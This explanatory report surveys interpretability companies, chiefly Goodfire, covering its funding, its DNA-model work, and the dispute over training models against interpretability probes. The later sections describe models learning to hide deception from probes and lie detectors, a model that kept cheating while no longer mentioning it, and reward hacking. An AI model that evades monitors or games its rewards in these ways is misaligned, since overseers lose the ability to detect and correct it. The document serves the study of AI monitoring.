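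Guide Labs is the only one of the five still selling explanations as its main product, and its difficulties may come as much from its model, Steerling, as from weak demand. A hospital would have to give up a good deal of accuracy to get explanations from Steerling. Nobody has yet offered buyers an explainable model as good as the one they already use.

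## Goodfire: founding, funding and what it sells

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, has raised about $207 million for interpretability, more than eight times as much as Resect AI. It first sold developers a way to look inside language models and now works with a small number of partners, several of them in biology and medicine.

### The founders

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Ho, the chief executive, previously founded RippleMatch, a recruiting startup. Balsam, the chief technology officer, was RippleMatch's founding engineer and led its machine learning team. McGrath, the chief scientist, started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024). He also co-wrote a paper on extracting new chess concepts from DeepMind's program AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster. Goodfire regards that paper as the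 first sign that people could learn something new by looking inside a model.

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation. In 2024, Deng gave its purpose as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. A later home page, *Understand + Edit + Interpret AI*, described the mission as solving "the technical alignment problem", meaning getting powerful AI to do what its developers intend. The company set out to explain other people's models, but it now also wants to shape how developers make them, and it says its mission is "to build the next generation of safe and powerful AI".

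### Three rounds in eighteen months

| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

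The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. If that figure includes the new money, the investors in the round received 12% of the company.

Menlo and B Capital had each invested in the round before the one they led. They knew the company well, but they also stood to gain from a higher valuation because they already owned shares. New investors joined each time, though, including Anthropic, which has a large interpretability team of its own, in the Series A. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

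None of the three announcements gives revenue or prices, so the rounds show what investors expect from Goodfire rather than what customers pay it.

### Ember

Goodfire's first platform was Ember, which let developers inspect and edit a model's features. Goodfire called it the company's flagship in April 2025 and promised "direct, programmable access" to a model's internals. It built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Goodfire had trained for Meta's open Llama 3 models. Goedecke, a software blogger, describes the general procedure behind such tools, which goes from raw activations to steering as follows:

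1. Engineers record the model's activations at a chosen layer and train an SAE on them.
2. A person or another language model labels each feature from the texts that activate it, for example as "legal advice".
3. The user searches the labels for a concept, or looks up which features are active on a particular text.
4. The user turns a feature up or down, and the platform changes the activations while the model is writing.

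A common way to carry out the last step is

*x*′ = *x* + (*c*′ − *c*)·*d*

where *x* is the activation, *d* is the feature's direction, *c* is its current coefficient and *c*′ is the value the user wants. Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps giving legal advice, and the feature for it has a coefficient of 3. Setting it to 0 subtracts three times the feature's direction from the activation. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to capture.

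Deng presented such editing as a way to avoid expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. But the shop could first try telling the chatbot not to give legal advice, which takes little effort. Neuronpedia also let people search and steer features for free, although it served researchers more than businesses. Like any tool of this kind, Ember needed access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models don't normally provide.

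### From a platform to partners

By February 2026, Goodfire was describing its product differently. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company's Series B announcement, presents a "model design environment", a platform for examining models and data, improving a model's behavior and monitoring it in use. The announcement does not mention Ember or explain the change. The new environment may have absorbed Ember, since the two do some of the same things.

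The way Goodfire sells its technology changed more clearly. Ember was meant to be a platform that worked with any model. Goodfire now says it engages "deeply and selectively", with its researchers and the customer's staff working in the same environment. It invited "a few select design partners" who want custom models to get in touch. This is closer to contract research than selling software, and harder to expand because each project takes researchers' time.

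Goodfire offers partners intentional design, its name for using interpretability to shape how a model trains and behaves. It also offers scientific discovery, in which researchers look inside a model trained on scientific data for things people don't yet know. The partners it names include Microsoft, the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group whose medical AI team is studying genomics models with Goodfire. In October 2025, Goodfire reported putting SAE-based probes into production at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to detect personal information.

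The Rakuten project is probably the best public evidence that a business has used Goodfire's methods in its ordinary operations. The use is modest, because it requires detecting a property of a text but not understanding how the model works.

### Features in a DNA model

Interpretability faces less competition from other methods in biology. Developers can instruct a chatbot in English, but Goodfire points out that nobody can prompt a model that "only speaks nucleotide". People also cannot easily judge such a model by reading its output.

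Goodfire's first major scientific project was on Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, announced in February 2025. Evo 2 processes DNA one letter at a time, much as a language model processes tokens. It can take in up to a million letters at once, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from all domains of life.

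According to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, the researchers trained SAEs on several layers and concentrated on layer 26, where the first features they looked at were the most interesting. The smaller version of Evo 2 has 32 layers, so this is later in the model than the layers Goodfire had used in language models. The researchers suggested this might be because DNA has only four letters. With so few possible next tokens, the model may need fewer layers to turn its internal representations into a prediction.

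Goodfire used a type of SAE called BatchTopK, which has no sparsity penalty. For each batch of *B* positions, it keeps the *kB* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With three positions and *k* = 2, it keeps six coefficients, perhaps four for a complicated position and one for each of the other two. Without the penalty, training also doesn't push the coefficients below what they should be. Goodfire found that this version had a lower training loss than a standard SAE and that its features looked just as clear.

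The researchers found features for DNA that codes for proteins, for the boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of a gene, and for DNA that came from viruses. Other features matched common shapes within proteins, such as spirals called alpha helices. These were more surprising because Evo 2 was trained only on DNA, and these shapes form only after a cell translates the DNA into a protein. In one stretch of the *E. coli* genome, the researchers compared these features with a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein model.

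### How well the Evo 2 features hold up

Goodfire and Arc checked many features against existing annotations, in which biologists have marked the known elements of a genome. They used a version of the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the marked element, and recall is the share of the element that the feature finds. Suppose a feature is active at 100 positions, 90 of them within genes for transfer RNA (a molecule that helps build proteins), and those genes cover 120 positions in total. Precision is 90%, recall is 75%, and

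F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public site that shows features across 100 bacterial genomes, reports "very high F1 scores" for many of the features. Anyone can check these scores, because the SAE is available for download as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from outside Goodfire and its partner, also provides evidence that SAEs can find known biology in Evo 2. It tested SAE features from the model against annotations of the human genome. The features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and those from intermediate layers did particularly well.

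There is less evidence that they have found anything new. Mukherjee, who wrote an explanation of the paper's labeling method, calls it "concept-first". The researchers started with a known concept and searched for features that distinguished it, instead of the usual approach of taking a feature and asking what it means. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it can only find concepts that biologists already have. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, said in the Series A announcement that Goodfire's tools had helped extract "novel biological concepts", but the examples in *Interpreting Evo 2* are all of familiar ones.

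Goodfire also hoped to steer Evo 2 into writing DNA for new proteins. In 2025 it reported only "early signs of life" and said steering Evo 2 was considerably harder than steering a language model.

In later work on Evo 2, Goodfire trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether a genetic variant causes disease. The probe has to combine activations from many positions, and averaging them loses information about which features occur together. If a DNA pattern and a structure are each present at half of the positions, both averages are 0.5 whether the two always coincide or never do. Goodfire's probe instead uses covariance, which is 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second.

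Goodfire's *Life Sciences* reports state-of-the-art accuracy on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants and their effects on health. Goodfire has released predictions for all 4.2 million variants in the database. Researchers can use the predictions without agreeing on what any feature means, although a prediction alone does not explain how a variant causes disease.

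### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's second major scientific project was for Prima Mente, an AI company that studies brain diseases. Its model Pleiades has seven billion parameters and was trained on DNA and methylation, small chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in blood, most of which come from dying cells. According to GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, the model can identify the type of cell a fragment came from, such as a neuron or an immune cell.

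Prima Mente needed to know what Pleiades was relying on. Goodfire says Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals to test specific biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) in the laboratory and move toward regulatory approval.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how the researchers did this. The data came from 81 people in a study at Oxford University, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The two groups were similar in age and sex.

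1. The researchers trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The activations contained accurate information about each fragment's methylation and length, and less about where in the genome it came from.
2. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
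3. They looked at how the activations represented length. Fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, and its curvature singled out certain lengths. One was 167 base pairs, a typical length for a fragment that was wrapped around a single protein core in a cell, including a short linker.
4. They built a much simpler classifier, without Pleiades. It could choose from seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates. The researchers repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the data and kept the 11 candidates that were chosen at least 90 times.

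The third and fourth steps go beyond analyzing one model. If fragment length carries information about Alzheimer's, a classifier that uses only length should work on other patients. The researchers tested this on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the same ranking measure as Guide Labs' AUC, on which random guessing would score 0.5.

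| Information used | AUROC on the OPTIMA group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Earlier studies had linked methylation to Alzheimer's, so Goodfire's researchers expected it to matter most. They say they looked closely at fragment length only because of what they saw in Pleiades.

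The result is promising but very uncertain. With only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may be no better than methylation. Fragment length could also reflect how the samples were handled rather than the disease. For example, a delay before processing a blood sample can change its mix of fragment lengths. Goodfire lists such confounding as a limitation and calls the work an "early proof-of-concept".

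The classifier did no better than chance on a group of people with Parkinson's disease (0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically and not brain disease in general. That may be right, but a classifier that didn't work on other datasets would give the same result.

Goodfire and Prima Mente did this validation themselves, using a second, independent group of patients. In January 2026 they were still working on tests with more people. A week later, in its Series B announcement, Goodfire presented the work as the first major discovery in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a large AI model, which was premature because the biomarker had been tested on 25 people.

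There is much better support for the more modest claim that interpretability helped choose which hypothesis to test. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length to look for tumors, so somebody might have tried it for Alzheimer's anyway. But Prima Mente had many other signals to choose from, and a cheap way to decide which to test first could be worth paying for even if some choices turn out wrong.

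### Are neural networks "already clean"?

Both scientific projects relied on SAEs to separate features that the network had supposedly mixed together. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that this separation may be largely unnecessary. Cammarata had studied image-recognition networks with Chris Olah at OpenAI, and had endorsed Goodfire in its 2024 seed announcement, before he joined the company.

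In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

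The last layer of InceptionV1 had been especially confusing, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design and weak research tools. After improvements to the design, with the same training data and size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This was not the result expected if networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have been the most confusing.

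Some neurons still seem to do several things, and Cammarata attributes most of these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function expands in small, related steps during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated.

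The figures for language models are more tentative. From early checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But the two projects used different models and tools, and the results depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages. Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise.

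### Praise and skepticism

The essay got a lot of attention. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Christopher Potts, however, said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

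Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. Labeling each neuron doesn't explain how millions of them work together, just as a person can know what every word in a book means without following its argument. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says some readers have taken the claims too far.

Goodfire has since published more evidence in a second post, summarized in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). In models that send each token through only some of their parts, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by just 2.9%. Goodfire also reports that automatically written explanations of neurons predict when they activate. But testingthewaters notes that a major purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate what models do in unexpected situations.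 An explanation that fits a neuron's behavior on ordinary text may not fit in those situations, which matter most for safety.

The essay is awkward for Goodfire because *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with Ho, had credited the company with disentangling superposition, which Cammarata now thinks was the wrong explanation for much of the evidence. Meanwhile, the researchers who came from Apollo are developing parameter decomposition on the assumption that a network's mechanisms are often spread across many neurons. Goodfire is therefore backing two quite different ideas about what the basic parts of a network are. That is probably wiser than committing to one when so little is settled, and few of the smaller groups could afford to do the same.

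### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its valuation in February. Chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to the article. That summer, OpenAI's staff had been trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

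The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed both a partnership and a possible acquisition, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organizations that would assess OpenAI's models from inside the company.

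The reported price is weak evidence of how well Goodfire's products sell. OpenAI had an urgent problem with its own models and was probably more interested in Goodfire's researchers and methods than in its customers. Investors could therefore profit even if Goodfire never finds a large market for interpretability, as long as one AI developer wants the team badly enough. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of the investors who would profit from a sale to OpenAI.

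## Goodfire's use of interpretability in training, and the dispute over it

Goodfire's most disputed research uses interpretability to shape models during training, instead of only examining them afterward. The company calls this "intentional design" and presented it in February 2026, around the time of its Series B. Critics fear that if developers train models on what interpretability tools detect, the tools will stop working as a check on those models.

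### Training as guesswork

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), chief scientist Tom McGrath argues that developers design models by "guess-and-check". They train a model, evaluate it, change whatever they think caused the problems, and train again. They can predict roughly how a model improves with scale, but not which behaviors it will learn from particular data. McGrath compares this to an open-loop controller, which follows a fixed plan without measuring the result, like a heater on a timer. Interpretability could provide measurements during training, so that developers could make corrections as a thermostat does.

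McGrath's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches the model both. To separate them, Goodfire takes the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's activations and scores how strongly the text would affect each one:

score = average over tokens of *c* · ⟨*d*, *g*⟩

Here *c* is the feature's coefficient, *d* is its direction, and *g* is the direction in which training pushes the activations. The brackets mean multiplying *d* and *g* entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose that, at one token, the arithmetic feature has a coefficient of 2 and a bracketed value of 0.4, while the pirate feature has a coefficient of 3 and a bracketed value of 0.5. Their scores are 0.8 and 1.5, so training on this token mostly teaches the model pirate talk. A person, or a language model following written principles, could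 then choose to keep only the arithmetic.

Deleting the pirate part of the training signal, the obvious approach, fails because the data still favor pirate talk, so the model learns it through other components. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change.

On The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), McGrath gave inoculation prompting, a method from other researchers, as an example of a better approach. If training rewards a model for cheating on a coding exercise when its instructions forbid cheating, the model learns to ignore instructions. Inoculation prompting instead tells the model that cheating is allowed in that exercise, so the reward teaches it much less about how to behave elsewhere.

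Much of intentional design was still a plan when the essay appeared. McGrath wrote that Goodfire's techniques could shape relatively simple behaviors, and the first published demonstration did not involve selecting parts of the training signal.

### The hallucination experiment

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and checking facts on the web each time is slow and expensive. The Goodfire researchers instead used probes to get the scores from a model's activations:

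1. Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the individual claims and checked them by searching the web.
2. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One locates claims in the text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is false.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide, in a separate context, whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response.
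4. Gemini graded examples of these responses. The researchers trained two more probes to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Gemma then went through 360 steps of reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scored legibility and relevance by reading the text. A correction that gets 0.9 for legibility, 1 for relevance and 0.7 from the probe receives a reward of 0.63, the product of the three scores. Garbled text that gets 0.95 from the probe but only 0.2 for legibility receives 0.19, so a high probe score brings little reward if the text is nonsense.

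The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text that the model being trained had written. They never read that model's own activations, so it could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

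### What the 58% consists of

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the study, reports that hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 questions held out of training. But this figure is for Gemma used with the probes. Whenever the probes flagged a claim, Gemma wrote 32 responses, and the reward probes helped choose the best one.

Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer while Gemma was still writing it. This kept later claims from building on earlier errors and may also have made Gemma more careful. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

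The original Gemma reduced hallucinations by about 31% with the same detection probes and inserted corrections, so roughly half of the overall reduction required no reinforcement learning. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, Gemma corrected 22% and properly retracted another 36%.

### Did Gemma learn to fool the probes?

To check for evasion, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations. The probes chose responses about as well as they did on the frozen copy, which suggests that training had not changed the representations they relied on. This comparison used only one training run.

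The researchers also checked whether Gemma had lowered its hallucination rate by giving vaguer or otherwise worse answers. It made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within one point, and the tenth fell by two. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

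Gemini with web search produced both the probes' training labels and the final hallucination counts. McGrath argued on The Cognitive Revolution that Gemma could hardly have fooled this check, because it would have had to predict what a smarter model would find online. His argument is convincing for deliberate evasion, but Gemma could still have learned to exploit mistakes that Gemini made in both roles, although the researchers audited the grading by hand.

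The frozen copy alone does not prevent evasion. In FAR.AI's experiments, the lie detectors also read the activations of an unchanged model, but the trained models still learned to word their lies so that weak probes missed them. Goodfire's probes were probably accurate enough to make honesty the easier option. Prasad and colleagues concede that this could change with more training. McGrath said that when they trained for longer, the model became incoherent before it showed any sign of subverting the probes.

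### Why critics want an untouched test

Dario Amodei has proposed using interpretability as a test set. Developers would keep it out of training and use it afterward to look for problems that a model's behavior does not reveal. For example, auditors might think there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive, and have a detector that catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the detector does not flag the model, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2.6%.

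If the developer had trained the model until this detector found nothing, the auditors could no longer use the detector to tell whether the model was honest. Training may well have made the model more honest, but it could also have taught the model to represent its deception in a way the detector misses.

Developers would also have few other ways to check a model. If they train it on its outputs, they can still check its written reasoning, and if they train it on that reasoning, they can still check its internals. Once they have trained it on its internals as well, they have no deeper layer to check.

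Something similar has already happened with written reasoning. When OpenAI penalized a model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model at first cheated less but later cheated without mentioning it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique".

A forum discussion from February 2026, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, applied this objection to Goodfire. One participant thought that choosing which parts of the training signal to use might make a difference. Another replied that this would work only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure to behave badly would move into the parts they did not understand.

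McGrath complained about guess-and-check and wanted to replace it, but one critic objected. When developers adjust a model only after evaluating its behavior, they are not optimizing its internals to look good, and the critic considered this among the best assurances currently available.

### Could different tools do the training and the testing?

McGrath accepts that the problem is real and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute. Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition might be suitable. A final test happens once, so it could use slower, more thorough methods, such as language models that answer questions about another model's activations, or AI agents that investigate a model for a long time.

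This proposal would work if the tools fail for different reasons. For example, if a model changes the direction in which it represents deception, an old probe may miss deception that a nonlinear detector or a new probe still finds. But McGrath admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so one change could defeat several at once. More flexible tools might be less vulnerable to this. Goodfire had not tested the proposal when it published the essay.

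Some defenders of the research also distinguish a fixed probe from one that researchers keep retraining. If a model learns to evade a fixed probe, a new probe may still detect what the old one missed. But if researchers retrain the probe throughout training, they block each method of evasion as it appears, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. On this view, the method that controls behavior best may also damage later tests the most.

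Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered a more general defense in the February discussion. He argued that people feel compassion just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to internal beliefs. Compassion does not usually disappear with age, which suggests that some ways of connecting internals to rewards are stable. Byrnes thought that finding a safe way to do this in AI would take theoretical work quite unlike Goodfire's, so his argument supports the general idea more than the company's version of it.

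### Would Goodfire sell this to frontier developers?

Critics also worried about Goodfire's incentives. The most detailed exchange is in *themanxloiner's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began with a question about Goodfire's funding. One critic described Goodfire as a lab whose "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment with interpretability and train against the measurement. The critic argued that investors must expect large profits from somewhere, and thought most of the money was in training the most capable models.

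McGrath replied that he would endorse using such a technique in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to the problem of separate tests. He also committed Goodfire not to work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic had expected Goodfire to start selling these techniques to frontier developers almost immediately, and called the first statement a substantial update.

McGrath also argued that frontier developers would be "terrible customers". There are few of them and each would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. A developer paying that much would have good reason to build the technology in-house instead. Goodfire could also hardly integrate its methods into another company's training system without revealing them.

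But he would not promise to refuse such customers, because Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring finished models, or limited techniques for purposes such as reducing hallucinations. And if Goodfire ever found a safe way to align models, the method would be worthless unless the companies building the most powerful models used it.

The critic doubted that integration would be so hard, because a developer could add a probe's score to the rewards it already uses late in training. The critic also expected a developer to buy Goodfire, which would avoid most of the obstacles McGrath had listed. The critic gave another reason for distrust, saying that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath said the company's standard paperwork no longer included them, but declined to discuss details and accepted that this would reduce trust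 in Goodfire.

Another participant pointed out that none of Goodfire's known work for customers involved training on interpretability. McGrath confirmed that intentional design was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profitability. That fits the customers Goodfire has named, who mostly wanted scientific findings or monitoring.

But on The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, described a larger role for interpretability in training. Goodfire's contracts start in the seven figures and include adapting models, mostly with conventional training for now. Balsam said Goodfire wants to do more of this through intentional design over time. He added that Goodfire also sells monitoring, so destroying the ability to monitor models would destroy part of its own business.

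Within a year of the critic's prediction about an acquisition, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. An acquisition would make McGrath's assurances much less useful, because the new owner would decide how to use the technology. OpenAI's interest does not show that it wanted to use interpretability in training.

Goodfire's founders have been cautious about recommending these methods. McGrath said nobody should use them on a frontier model at the current level of understanding. He first wanted tests in which auditors try to find faults hidden in a model, to show that training with the methods had not made the faults harder to find. Balsam would not yet use the methods to make a model less deceptive, and thought perhaps nobody ever should.

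Goodfire was also withholding some of its research, partly for commercial reasons and partly, McGrath said, so that it could still back away from the methods if they turned out to be dangerous. The precaution is sensible, but it made the company's safety claims harder for outsiders to check.

### What happened when researchers tested it

Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that the benefits and risks of training on internals needed more research. Libon and colleagues agreed in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), and tested the method that McGrath had called an "extremely bad idea". In this method, the training signal flows back through the probe and specifies exactly how the model's activations should change to get a better score.

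For each token, the probe gave a score *z*, with positive values indicating harmful content, and training tried to reduce

max(0, 1 + *z*)

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to this penalty, and a token scoring −1 or below adds nothing. A second term kept the model close to its original behavior on harmless tasks.

With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models still complied with harmful requests, as critics would expect. This probe was "frozen" in a different sense from Goodfire's, because its weights were fixed but it read the activations of the model being trained.

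When Libon and colleagues kept updating the probes during training, the models gave harmful answers much less often, and a reasoning model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

New linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. For dishonesty, they scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. This is evidence against the worry that repeatedly updating a probe makes a model unreadable, at least for the amount of training in these experiments.

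A probe can discourage harmful content without teaching the model what to say instead, and the new behavior was not always what a developer would want. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". Many other answers were disrupted text, and the models almost never refused explicitly.

Goodfire published a broader study in November. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish between a model expressing a concept and relying on it. A hiring model may recognize an applicant's gender, for example, but should not base its score on it. To reduce reliance, they add a penalty to training:

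total loss = task loss + λ · (effect of the concept on the output)²

If a small step in the gender direction changes an applicant's score at a rate of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25λ. The penalty is zero if the step doesn't change the score, even when the model still represents gender.

One test used an image classifier trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, every water bird was in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so the classifier could succeed by looking only at the background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy, while training with versions of the penalty reached 93% to 97.7%. With some versions, the original probe could still identify the background almost perfectly. With the most accurate versions, the probe's accuracy fell to roughly chance, apparently because the model had stopped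 representing the background.

Fel and colleagues also found two ways information could survive without the original probe detecting it. When they penalized a fixed direction, the model moved the background information to another direction. When they applied an existing method for erasing concepts at a middle layer, the original probe scored 0.44 and a new linear probe only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again two layers later. Critics worry about this kind of hiding, although here it occurred in an image model and involved no deception.

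Whether a concept remains detectable depends on what the auditor may change. Fel and colleagues define five levels: reusing the original probe, fitting a new linear one, fitting a nonlinear one, reading another layer, and using a separate model. In a language model trained not to exploit flaws in its tests, letting the training signal flow through the probe badly degraded the original probe's performance, but a new linear probe worked.

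They also repeated Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment with rewards from a frozen copy of the model. Compared with continuously updated probes, this led to less harmful behavior at the same level of general ability, and better detection afterward. This supports the design of the hallucination experiment, although Goodfire has an interest in that conclusion.

A worse score from an old probe doesn't prove evasion either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Auditors would need to refit probes because they can go out of date even when the reward doesn't involve them.

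These experiments show that training on internals does not always destroy the ability to monitor a model. They also confirm that a particular probe can fail while the behavior it was meant to remove continues, which supports FAR.AI's advice to keep separate detectors out of training.

But refitting a probe requires correctly labeled examples. Libon and colleagues had harmful and harmless answers, and Prasad and colleagues could check claims on the web. Nobody has comparable labels for a capable model that hides its aims, and the UK AI Security Institute, in its work on lie detection, found it hard even to establish what models believe. The evidence is therefore weakest for deception, where critics most want a test that is kept out of training and where Goodfire itself advises against using these methods for now.

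## Transluce: a nonprofit building public tools for examining AI models

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that builds public tools for examining AI models. Its founders argued that people can trust an assessment of a model only if outsiders can check the tools used to make it. Goodfire, by contrast, withheld some of its research, partly for commercial reasons.

### The founders' argument

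Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt, the chief executive, is an associate professor at UC Berkeley and previously worked at OpenAI, according to SCAI's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from MIT. She co-led work there on MAIA, an AI agent that investigates a neuron by proposing inputs, looking at the resulting activations and designing new experiments, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*.

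In their launch letter, Transluce's founders wrote that a model's activations, possible behaviors and training data are too large for people to go through by hand. They wanted to train AI agents to examine this material and explain their findings. They argued that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own models' safety, because the companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. They therefore thought the tools should be open source, so that anyone could check them for mistakes.

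Transluce planned to start with open models so that others could repeat each analysis. Once the public had tested the tools, Transluce would work with AI companies and governments to bring their internal assessments up to the same standard.

### Donors from the companies it examines

Transluce is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit registered as Clarity AI Research Inc. In a fundraising appeal from around December 2025, it set a target of $11 million for the year and hoped to raise $2 million of that on Manifund. About 60% would go to expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget, and 15% to testing new models and urgent risks. Governance and new research directions would get 10% each, and overhead would get the remaining 5%.

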